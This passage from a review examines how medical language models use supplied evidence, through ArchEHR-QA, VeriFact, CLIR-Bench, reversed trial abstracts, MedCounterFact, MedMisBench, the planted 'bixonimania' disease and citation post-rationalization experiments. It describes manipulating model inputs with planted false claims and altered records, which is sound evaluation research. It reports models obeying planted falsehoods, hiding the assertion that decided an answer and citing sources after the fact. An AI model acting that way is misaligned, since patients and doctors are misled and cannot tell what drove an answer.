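LAMAR won only under the second of two scorings. The organisers first compared answers with the notes, using preliminary sentence labels, and later with clinicians' answers, using corrected labels. The DMIS Lab team came first under the first scoring, with 53.7% overall, and nineteenth under the second, with 34.1%. Most of its loss was in relevance, which fell from 48.8% to 15.4%, probably because its answers stayed very close to the wording of the notes. The sentence-copying program showed the same pattern, with by far the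 highest relevance when the notes were the reference (45.0%) and nearly the lowest when clinicians' answers were (30.3%). The organisers' baseline, a single Llama 3.3 model instructed to cite, would have beaten 9 of the 24 teams under the second scoring.

The 2026 competition split the work into four tasks and added cases. The new set has 147 test cases and 20 development cases, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). In one task, systems had to find the sentences needed to answer a question. The team Neural had the best F1, 63.7%, and the seventh-placed team had 60.2%, according to *Evidence Scoring on ArchEHR-QA* (2026), a page on Wizwand that collects benchmark results. In another task, systems received a finished answer and had to match each of its sentences to the note. The best F1 was 81.5%, and eight teams scored above 78%, according to Wizwand's *Evidence Alignment on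 ArchEHR-QA (test)* (2026).

The 18-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two tasks used different numbers of cases and different labels. Some gap is still expected, since a system can use a finished answer to work out which facts to look for. The gap also means that current systems are better at finding support for an existing answer than at finding the evidence an answer needs. A system that writes first and cites later can therefore look well grounded while missing part of the evidence. At least one 2026 team built its method around writing the answer first (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026)).

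### Copying sentences from the record

One way to stop a model from misreporting the record is to let it only quote. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that comes close to this. A language model marks the relevant sentences in the note, then writes a template for the answer. Software pastes the marked sentences into it word for word.

Pasting sentences from the record into the answer guarantees that the pasted text is in the record. The system can't turn 10 mg into 100 mg, and a reader can find each sentence immediately. The answer also necessarily depends on the evidence in a limited way, because any edit to a pasted sentence in the record also changes the answer.

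The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of sentences or the words around them. In the paper's own example, a relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair of an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The model's template says the repair was performed "due to:" and the software pastes three sentences below it. The first gives the reason, which is that the aneurysm had ruptured. The second describes the operation, and the third says that the wound is healing well. All three sentences are accurate, but the template wrongly presents the state of the wound after surgery as a cause of the surgery.

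A quotation can also be accurate but out of date. In the bile duct case, according to sentence 2, doctors did not remove any stones because the patient's blood was clotting too slowly. Sentence 7 records that they removed several at a second procedure. If a system pasted only sentence 2, the reader would think the stones were still there.

The system often broke its own rule because its answers ran over the 75-word limit and a model had to shorten them. In the aneurysm example, the shortened answer ends with "See also" and the number of the sentence about the wound, but no longer includes the fact from that sentence.

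Copying gave no clear advantage in the competition either. Kovács and colleagues reported beating the organisers' baseline by 42.0% to 30.7% overall, but by only 38.6% to 38.1% under the second scoring. Their system found 66% of the essential sentences, twice the baseline's share, but only 34% of the sentences it cited were essential. A doctor who intends to read the quotations may accept the inessential ones in order to miss fewer essential ones.

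### Checking a hospital summary against the whole record

Longer documents, such as discharge summaries, need a different check. Doctors write these summaries when patients leave hospital, and hospitals increasingly want language models to draft them. *VeriFact* (2025), by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, describes a system that checks each statement in such a draft against the patient's notes. It works like atomic fact-checking, but with the patient's record in place of the guidelines. The system searches the notes for facts related to the statement, and a model judge decides whether they support it.

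The researchers tested VeriFact on the part of the summary that describes the hospital stay, and clinicians labelled the same statements. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time, while VeriFact agreed with a consensus of the clinicians up to 92.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the 92.7% comes from the best of several versions, and comparison with a consensus slightly favors VeriFact, as it did GPT-4 in SourceCheckup. Agreement is also easy to achieve when most statements are true, as the ratings of OpenEvidence's citations showed, so a hospital would need to know how many of the false statements VeriFact catches.

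A true statement can fail the check if the search misses the relevant note or nobody wrote the fact down. Hospital notes also contain errors, and doctors often copy old notes into new ones, so a false statement such as a wrong diagnosis can appear in many notes and pass. The check also can't detect what the draft leaves out, such as a drug that the patient must stop taking.

The definition of an error also matters. *CuraView* (2026) describes a similar system that checks discharge summaries for statements that contradict the record. Under that definition, an invented penicillin allergy would count as an error only if the record contradicted it. VeriFact applies a stricter test by checking whether the record supports each statement. This catches such inventions but raises more false alarms.

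Like SourceCheckup, VeriFact examines only the finished text, so a statement that the patient has high blood pressure would pass if it matched the record, even if the model had guessed it from the patient's age.

### Editing measurements from intensive care

CLIR-Bench tests directly whether a model's answers depend on the patient's record, by changing the record. Nie and colleagues took 500 intensive-care stays from MIMIC and wrote 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 11 measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Each question comes with the measurements that decide the answer and a fixed rule for deriving it, so the researchers can change a measurement and recompute the correct option.

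One printed question asks for the diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two usual numbers, at the time when the systolic pressure was lowest. The options are four ranges, and the correct one is 11 to 15.1. The paper prints no edited version, but an edit could work like this:

1. In the original table, the diastolic reading nearest to the lowest systolic one is, say, 13. The correct option is 11 to 15.1.
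2. The decisive edit changes that reading to 62. The correct option becomes 59.6 to 67.7, and a model that uses the table should switch to it.
3. The irrelevant edit leaves that reading alone and changes, say, a temperature from another day. A model that uses the table should keep its answer.

A diastolic pressure of 13 is extremely low, so a model that answered from general knowledge would probably avoid the first option both before and after the edit. This could produce a flip rate near zero.

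After decisive edits, the four groups of models had flip rates between 0.31% and 1.14%. After irrelevant edits, the score for keeping the right answer was near 25% for three groups and 11.5% for the fourth. Taken literally, these figures mean that decisive edits changed about one answer in a hundred, while irrelevant edits changed at least three in four. Such behavior seems implausible, and the paper gives no formula for either rate.

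Both numbers make more sense if they count only correct answers, so that a flip means the model was right before the edit and right again after it. A model that always picked the same letter would then have a flip rate of zero and would be right both before and after an irrelevant edit about a quarter of the time, which is close to the measured results. But always picking the same letter can't be the whole explanation, because in another test the time-series forecasting models switched answers in 55% of cases when the researchers hid measurements that didn't matter. Either way, the models did not follow the decisive measurements, though it is unclear how often they stuck to one answer and how often they made a new guess.

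The choice of models explains much of the editing results. Every model in the editing test scored near chance on the unedited questions, whereas GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi 2.6, which the editing results don't include, scored about 50%.

The length of the tables explains less than one might expect. Most groups barely improved when Nie and colleagues supplied only the deciding measurements, even though these are easy to miss in the full tables, where vital signs fill most rows and laboratory results are rare. The exception was Qwen3.5, a family of small models, which improved more on questions that asked for a summary of the patient's condition.

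Many of the questions test counting and arithmetic more than medicine. One is whether the data show a heart rate above 126.9 in the first six hours. All four options are "yes" and differ only in whether two, three, four or five of the nine readings were above it. Another question has four long summaries as options, with the same wording and slightly different numbers. In the correct one, the patient's lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, fell from 532 to 3.4. Lactate is normally below 2 and a value in the hundreds is impossible, so the first number probably comes from a different blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. A model with good medical knowledge could reasonably treat that table as unreliable.

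The result is therefore only weak evidence that models ignore patient data in general. Models often change their answers when researchers edit a clinical trial's abstract, which states the decisive finding in a sentence.

### Which findings change a diagnosis

A changed answer is a crude measure, because a model may become much less confident without changing its choice. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured the confidence itself. They split each case into separate findings, such as a cough or a family history of asthma, and listed the candidate diagnoses as lettered options. For any set of visible findings *T*, the margin of a diagnosis *d* is

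*v*(*T*) = *s*(*d*) − the highest *s* among the other diagnoses,

where *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an option's letter. A positive margin means that the model prefers *d*.

The main test used 500 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients, with eight findings in each. The researchers ran every case with all 256 combinations of findings shown or hidden. This let them measure interactions, the effects that findings have together beyond their separate effects. For two findings *a* and *b*, the interaction is

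*v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(neither).

Suppose the margin for pneumonia is −1 with neither fever nor cough, 0 with fever alone, 1 with cough alone and 4 with both. Fever alone adds 1 and cough alone adds 2, so the margin with both would be 2 if the effects simply added. The actual margin is 4, so the interaction is 2.

The test used five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, the correct diagnosis was myasthenia gravis, an immune disease that weakens the muscles, and the findings included a family history of it. Removing the family history lowered Qwen's margin, the log-odds of the correct answer letter against its nearest rival, by 9.50. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the odds fell by a factor of about 13,000, but Qwen still chose the correct diagnosis. BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13, a factor of about 460 on the same assumption, and it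 switched to a wrong diagnosis.

These models clearly used the record, but they gave the family history too much weight. It makes myasthenia gravis somewhat more likely, but it shouldn't outweigh the patient's symptoms by so much. The models seem to have matched the disease name in the finding to the same name among the options. An ordinary removal test would have scored BioMistral's change as a success because the answer depended on the evidence. A doctor has to judge whether it depended on the right evidence, and by the right amount.

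Five medical reviewers did this for 130 of the strongest interactions. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. The sample deliberately included many suspicious cases, so the share judged invalid doesn't estimate how often models misuse evidence. All 11 invalid interactions involved findings that the patient did not have. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for allergic sinusitis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. However, the reviewers accepted 9 of the 20 interactions that the software had flagged for this kind of misuse.

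Evidence that looks odd is often legitimate, because its meaning depends on the diagnosis. A finding that lowers the margin for asthma may do so because it supports pneumonia. A rash has no bearing on an inguinal hernia (a bulge in the groin), and when the researchers removed the skin findings from one such case, the margin for the correct diagnosis rose by 2.25 points. In a case of lupus, an immune disease that commonly affects the skin, removing the skin findings lowered the margin by 7.50 points, as it should. A rule that treated skin findings as irrelevant would have wrongly counted their use in the lupus case as a mistake.

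Simpler removal tests missed most of the 11 invalid interactions in the audit. Hiding one finding at a time detected none, and hiding up to two detected four. The full search detected all 11, but this was certain in advance because the reviewers had drawn their sample from its results. Still, a test that deletes one fact at a time will miss misuse that appears only when several facts occur together.

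The other weakness is that the result can depend on how a fact is removed. When Liao and colleagues wrote "not specified" in place of a deleted finding, BioMistral's suspicious interactions fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case, while Qwen's fell only from 2.38 to 2.17. Most of what looked like misuse in BioMistral was apparently a reaction to the missing line.

### The same support rate with and without the record

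Removing the whole record shows what a model would have written anyway. Gonehal and colleagues built the Hallucination Dependence Index on this idea. If *U*₀ is the rate of unsupported content without the evidence and *U*₁ is the rate with it, their definition amounts to

HDI = (*U*₀ − *U*₁) / *U*₀.

An index of 1 means the evidence removed all the unsupported content, and 0 means it removed none. The index is negative if the evidence increased the unsupported content. Two hypothetical systems show why the support rate alone isn't enough.

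| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported, with the record | 87% | 87% |
| Unsupported claims with the record (*U*₁) | 13% | 13% |
| Unsupported claims without the record (*U*₀) | 20% | 80% |
| HDI | (20 − 13) / 20 = 0.35 | (80 − 13) / 80 = 0.84 |

An auditor checking the finished summaries would rate C and D equally. But 80% of what C wrote without the record was correct, so the record improved its work only a little. Guessing that well is plausible when patients are as similar as the lung cancer cases in the real study. C would do worst on an unusual patient, whose record differs from its guesses.

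Gonehal and colleagues measured how much the text a model wrote without evidence overlapped in meaning with the text it wrote with evidence, to distinguish such guessing from a refusal to write without evidence. A high overlap would have meant that the model was reusing what it had already assumed. The overlap was 3.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, the model that mostly declined.

The index can also make a worse system look better, because it rises when a model makes more unsupported claims without the evidence. With the evidence, 93.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were supported, compared with 81.9% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers argue that the index reverses this ranking. Without the evidence, however, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%, so on these figures the older model was safer under both conditions. A hospital choosing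 between them should look at *U*₀ and *U*₁ separately, since *U*₀ indicates how a model behaves when the record fails to load.

The index also does not show where the supported claims came from. It counts only errors that disappeared, and a model could avoid them by writing more cautiously whenever a record is present, while still guessing the tumor's stage. Changing the stage in the record and asking for a second summary would show whether the model used the recorded stage.

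## Changing the results of clinical trials to see whether answers follow

When researchers edited the decisive measurements in intensive-care records, models almost never switched to the new correct answer. A clinical trial abstract is a much easier test, because researchers can reverse its main result by changing a few words.

### Reversing the outcomes of 250 cancer trials

Windisch's team used 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had a single primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial succeeded. Two of the researchers had labelled the trials for an earlier study, and by those labels 146 (58.4%) met their endpoint. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to classify each trial as "positive" or "negative" from five different inputs. The table gives their accuracy. In the last two rows, the correct answer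 is the reversed one.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title alone | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| Article's identifier (DOI) alone | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the original identifier | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers changed as little of each abstract as they could. An invented example shows the kind of edit, with the changed words in italics.

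> **Original.** Patients with advanced lung cancer received drug A or chemotherapy. Median survival without tumor growth, the primary endpoint, was 8.1 months with drug A and 5.4 months with chemotherapy, *a significant difference* (P = *0.002*). Drug A *prolonged* survival without tumor growth.
>
> **Edited.** Patients with advanced lung cancer received drug A or chemotherapy. Median survival without tumor growth, the primary endpoint, was 8.1 months with drug A and 5.4 months with chemotherapy, *but the difference was not significant* (P = *0.38*). Drug A *did not prolong* survival without tumor growth.

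Without the abstract, a model can only recall or guess the result from the title. Few titles reveal the result, since the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the outcomes. A model that read the result from those 13 and answered "positive" for the rest would score at most 64%. The models scored 79 to 88%, so they must have used subtler clues in the titles, such as the type of drug, or recognised the trials.

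Models could quite plausibly recognize the trials. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes a test in which four models received only the design details of 675 late-stage cancer trials, without titles or registration numbers. The models produced the exact eight-digit registration number for 43 to 69% of the trials. When they gave a definite answer about whether a trial had run to completion or stopped early, they were right 72 to 87% of the time.

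The identifier is a code with almost no medical content, so it tests recall with fewer clues. Only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the 58.4% that answering "positive" every time would score. Even its small advantage might come from patterns in the codes, which can indicate the journal and the year. Windisch's team suggests swapping identifiers between trials to test this.

The reversed abstracts contradict any information the models already had about the real trials. Nearly all of the abstracts kept their original titles, and the models could usually infer the original outcome from the title. The models still followed the edited text. The accuracies in the first and fourth rows imply that each model changed its answer on at least about 90% of the trials.

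Adding the original identifier made little difference. It mostly affected failed trials that the researchers had edited to show success. Of these 104 trials, Claude missed about eight without the identifier and ten with it, while Gemini missed about four without it and eight with it. Differences this small could be due to chance, because the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were slightly more accurate on the reversed abstracts than on the real ones, perhaps because the edits stated the outcome more plainly. The experiment therefore shows that models follow an explicit statement of the result, but not that they read the abstracts carefully. Authors sometimes describe a nonsignificant difference as a trend toward benefit, so a model that relied on the concluding sentence over the numbers would do well on the edited abstracts and could still misinterpret a real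 one.

Models seem less responsive when the deciding fact is a detail about the patient. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) found that models often kept applying a drug-safety rule after the details that made it relevant had changed.

### Right, retrieved and random abstracts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) varied which abstract the model received without altering the evidence. GPT-4o wrote a question from each of 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, with "yes", "no" or "no evidence" as the answer. Without any abstract, GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly. Its accuracy rose from 59% for reviews with fewer than ten citations to 79% for those with more than a hundred, as would be expected if it was recalling well-known research.

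The researchers then took 500 questions that GPT-5 had answered wrongly and asked them again with different abstracts:

- With the abstract that the question came from, GPT-5 answered 79% correctly.
- With three abstracts from a PubMed search that excluded the original, it answered 23% correctly.
- With a random abstract, it answered 10% correctly.

The last figure probably reflects variation between runs, since some wrong answers become right when a model tries again. If so, the search results contributed about 13 points, not 23.

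Wang and Chen also give figures for the whole question set, 93.2% with the right abstract and 75.2% with the search results, but these are extrapolations. Both match the sum of the 67.8% of questions already answered correctly and the corrected share of the remaining 32.2%. This calculation assumes that no abstract turns a right answer into a wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval sometimes does this, so 75.2% is probably too high.

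GPT-5 still missed 21% of the 500 questions when given the right abstract, or about 7% of all the questions. Many of these may have the wrong official answer. When the researchers checked 100 question-and-answer pairs by hand, 86 fully matched the abstract and another 6 partly did. GPT-5's main difficulty was getting the right abstract. Once it had the abstract, it may have used it almost perfectly, which fits the results on reversed trials.

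Other wrong evidence can do much more harm than the random abstracts did. *MedFabric* (2026) tests whether models can spot small fabrications in medical statements. A strong model scored 91% with the right passage and 35% with a wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. Letting a detector decline to judge when the search seemed unreliable raised its score from 61% to 74%.

### Trials of hammers and mustard gas

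An edit that reverses a cancer trial is believable, because cancer trials often fail. Mo and colleagues made edits that no doctor would believe. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions based on the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the trials that the review relied on, about two on average. GPT-5 mini made altered copies of each question and its trials, replacing the treatment throughout with one of four things:

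- a made-up word such as "blirbex", about which a model can have no stored knowledge
- a real medical treatment for something else, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas, often with the words "toxic dose" added

GPT-5 mini refused to make three of the toxic edits, which left 809 altered questions.

One altered trial replaces ibuprofen with a hammer. In the altered version, 219 children with ear infections received an antibiotic along with a hammer, acetaminophen or a placebo. After 48 hours, 7% of the hammer group were still in pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, answered without hedging that a hammer relieves pain better than a placebo.

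The researchers tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1. All are now old, and five have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered under four prompts. One included no trials, and another included them without further advice. A third told the model to be skeptical and lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence seemed weak or implausible, and the last told it to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer.

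The main measure, the Evidence Adherence rate, is the share of responses that give the same answer as the original review. A high rate is a sign of skill on the unaltered trials, but on the altered ones it means that the model handled an absurd treatment, such as a hammer, as if it were a real drug like ibuprofen. Comparing the two rates is therefore useful, because a sensible model's rate should fall sharply when the treatment becomes absurd.

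It hardly fell when the models were given the trial reports. Without the reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often about the altered treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge but mostly stopped using it when given a trial report. The expert prompt made no difference. With the skeptical prompt, replacing the real treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points. The largest Llama model did no better than the smallest.

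Two other remedies, tested on two small models, also had little effect. In one, a second model flagged absurd or dangerous claims in the text. In the other, the model first answered without the trials, then received that answer alongside them. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept evidence that the prompt had just described as suspect.

### Signs of doubt before the answer

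Doubts in a model's reasoning might not appear in its final answer, so Mo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the reasoning that the models wrote. The models rarely objected explicitly, though one wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's validity. More often, a model that noticed something odd explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Without the trials, often well over half of the responses about everyday objects contained some sign of doubt. With the trials, these signs were much less common, and up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances contained none.

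Some of this explaining away is reasonable. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" in its answer about the children with ear infections, although the altered text no longer named the drug. A person reading that a hammer had outperformed acetaminophen in a pain trial would also suspect an error in the text and try to work out the real treatment. But a person would point out the error, and Qwen instead concluded that hammers are effective.

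The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to separate 50 everyday objects from 50 medical treatments in Qwen2.5-7B. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in an altered trial. At first the probe classified the toaster as an object, but after about six mentions it consistently classified it as a treatment. The change was much weaker when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical language alone did not cause it.

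Mo and colleagues conclude from this that the text overwrote the model's knowledge of toasters, but one word in one small model is too little evidence for that. By the sixth mention, a human reader would also take "toaster" as the name of whatever the trial was testing, without forgetting what a toaster is. Asking the model at that point whether toasters can treat disease would have shown whether the knowledge was still available.

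*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that researchers could read the strength of medical evidence from models' internal numbers, but not from the grades the same models gave when asked. If this holds more generally, a model could contain signs that a trial is unreliable and still report its result with confidence.

### Following evidence and questioning it

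In both the cancer experiment and MedCounterFact, the models gave the answer that the supplied text supported, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Windisch's team could reasonably count this as a success, but Mo and colleagues had reason to be alarmed. A model that relies heavily on the supplied evidence is therefore not necessarily safe. A safe system follows sound evidence, even when it conflicts with its training, and flags evidence that can't be right.

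A rough calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose that one trial report in a thousand is fabricated or garbled, and that one household object in a million relieves earache. If faulty reports were as likely as sound ones to make the claim, a report that a hammer relieves earache would be about a thousand times more likely to be faulty than true. By the same reasoning, a report of failure in the edited cancer abstracts is nearly always best taken at face value, because about 42% of the real trials failed.

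One can object that the models in MedCounterFact were only following instructions. The prompts gave them articles and asked a question about those articles, and the altered article does report less pain in the hammer group. Someone who uses a model to collect results from hundreds of trials needs it to report each result as written. A model that replaced surprising results with expected ones would be useless for this work, and would do the most damage when a new trial overturned accepted practice.

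This objection is strong when the user wants a summary but much weaker when the user wants advice, because a patient who asks whether a treatment works will act on the answer. A model can also report a result while doubting it, for example by writing that the trial favors the hammer but that the text must contain an error. The multiple-choice format left little room for this in the final answer, though it offered "uncertain" as an option and asked for a rationale. When Mo and colleagues let the models answer freely, the models still mostly accepted the evidence.

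The researchers decline to say how a model should respond to every piece of false evidence. They accept that following the supplied text is usually desirable and that the right boundary is unclear, but they claim that current models have no boundary at all. That claim is slightly too strong, because "uncertain" answers did rise a little, though far too little to protect anyone.

A tester should measure both the flip rate, which is how often a system follows believable edits, and how often the system objects to absurd ones. A system that copies whatever it reads would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

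### Newer models and more believable falsehoods

Doctors are more likely to meet a plausible false claim, such as a wrong dose threshold or an invented exception to a guideline, than an absurd one. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one plausible false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

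At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36% of its originally correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on the original questions, but at high reasoning effort it abandoned 65% of its correct answers, slightly more than at low effort. So neither greater medical knowledge nor longer reasoning reliably keeps a model from abandoning correct answers.

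The apparent source of a claim affected the answers more than almost any other factor. Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence was attributed to a guideline or similar authority, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it was attributed to a patient. Giving guidelines more weight than patients' theories is generally sensible, but a model can't verify that a guideline is genuine, so a false claim written in the style of one gets the same weight.

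It may sometimes have been reasonable for models to change their answers. In a sample of 89 questions, reviewers with clinical training judged that the original answer remained correct in only 84% after the false claim was added. Exam candidates also learn to treat everything in a question as true, and a model trained on exams might do the same. Even so, in a separate sample of 89 responses from three strong configurations, reviewers found that 38% gave a wrong answer, clearly used the false claim and risked serious harm.

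Models may not be weighing the false claim as evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of false sentence on 8,627 of the same questions. One kind made a clinical claim in favor of a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the wrong option was correct. The table shows how often each model then chose that option.

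| Model | False clinical claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The assertion influenced all three models more, although it gives no reason and would be less persuasive to a reader who weighed evidence. A model can therefore change its answer after an edit because it follows anything in the input that sounds like an answer. This also matters for Windisch's experiment, because each edited abstract stated its conclusion outright.

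GPT-5.4 resisted the false clinical claims much better than the two open models, but its visible answers usually did not mention them. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its responses to the bare assertion left it out, and 61% of those responses adopted the wrong option. A doctor who read only the answer could not tell that the assertion had determined it.

A model can express doubt about evidence and still accept a wrong answer later. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes conversations in which a user pressed a medical vision-language model to accept a wrong answer and showed it a fabricated document. In 915 conversations, a model rejected the document while still giving the correct answer. In 40% of these, it later switched to the wrong one.

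### Contradictory, retracted and planted sources

Searches often return sources that disagree. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, collected 920 pairs of real documents that gave opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. GPT-4o, an old model, answered 77.5% correctly without documents, 97.5% with the correct document and 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both, it answered 94.5% correctly when the correct document came first and 81.1% when that document came second. Reordering search results could therefore change some answers.

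The objection about following instructions also applies here, because the prompt told the models to answer from the documents. A model that followed this instruction would give the wrong answer when its only document was incorrect. GPT-4o did not follow the instruction in most cases, which was right if the aim was to inform a patient. Medical training made one small model less likely to be misled by the incorrect documents and another more likely, so it is not a dependable remedy.

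Retracted papers are harder to recognize because they may contain no visible errors. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models answered that the article had not been retracted in 82 to 88% of cases. They wrongly identified only 28 of 34,070 valid articles as retracted. Skepticism would not solve this problem, since a fraudulent abstract can be as plausible as an honest one. An assistant needs to look up each article's retraction status before using it.

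Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who works at a Swedish research organisation, tested how chatbots handle planted evidence by inventing a disease called bixonimania. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two research reports about it on sites that do not require peer review, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the reports referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity still treated the disease as real, Futurism reports. In 2026, the journal *Nature* received a reply from ChatGPT that the condition was probably made up and, a few days later, a reply that it was real.

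Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blog posts to have more influence than the reports. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she compares preprints, papers that haven't been peer reviewed, to tabloids and says she was surprised that AI systems gave them so much weight. The episode doesn't show whether the chatbots had learned about bixonimania in training or found it by searching. If they found it by searching, their answers would pass a test of whether they depended on the retrieved evidence, even though that evidence was made up.

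Web search can also help models reject false claims. Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web and check their sources on the hardest questions in the collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro then abandoned 16% of its correct answers when given a false claim, down from 82%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 41%. Warning models that the added text might be false helped much less, reducing the share of abandoned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points on a separate sample. Search lets a model compare the claim with other sources, so it would not have helped with bixonimania if the only pages about the disease were the ones its inventor had planted.

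## Citations added after the answer, and training against them

A model can base its answer on the evidence in its input and still cite the wrong passage. It can also answer from stored knowledge and cite a passage that happens to agree. Editing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes doesn't test the citation, so Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment in which the answer should stay the same and only the citation might change.

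### Moving a citation with a few copied words

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and adds citations. Asked for the biggest penguin in the world, it writes "Emperor Penguin" and cites a passage.
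2. The researchers copy the cited words, usually only two to four, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

A passage on another subject that ends with the words "Emperor Penguin" gives no evidence about which penguin is biggest, so a model that cites the source of its claim should not cite it. Command R+ cited such a passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it.

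The last result, which the paper's abstract describes as up to 57% of citations, is how often Command R+ cited the copied words. The abstract's wording is easy to misread as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The figure also counts only cases where the original statement reappeared in the second answer, which happened 63 to 70% of the time. Out of all 702 questions in that group, the rate would be about 36 to 40%. Command R+ can also attach several citations to the same words, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage alongside the correct one.

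The test also doesn't show where the statement came from. The model may have taken the fact about the penguin from the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words. In that case, the citation would be unreliable, but the answer would still depend on the evidence. Full post-rationalization also requires that the statement came from stored knowledge. This is at least possible, because Command R+ drafts an answer without citations before it writes the cited version. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, the models also wrote each claim as a complete sentence before attaching a quotation.

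### What the control changed

A passage might attract a citation even without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control for this. They ran the model on the same input without the copied words and subtracted:

effect of the copied words = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the input.

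The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the copied words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited in the first answer | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting any citation to it | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

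The control in the first row had to be zero because removing the copied words restores the original input. The researchers ran the model without randomness, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The control in the second row needed new runs because the researchers had replaced the passage as well as adding words. Across all models and question sets, replacing the passage without adding the words led to a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

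The control mattered most in the third row. The researchers had picked those passages because the first answer already cited them, so the 84% rate alone isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the copied words raised the rate by 13 points, though this result is based on only 69 claims.

So the control showed that one way of counting was misleading, but it did not change the main measure. It cannot explain why the rate for relevant but uncited passages fell from 57% in the original experiment to 14% on questions from the same collection. The experiments used different models, and Qwen could not add a second citation beside the correct one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted cases in which the original words did not return. Excluding those cases would raise the 14% only to about 20%, so the choice of model and the citation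 format probably explain most of the difference.

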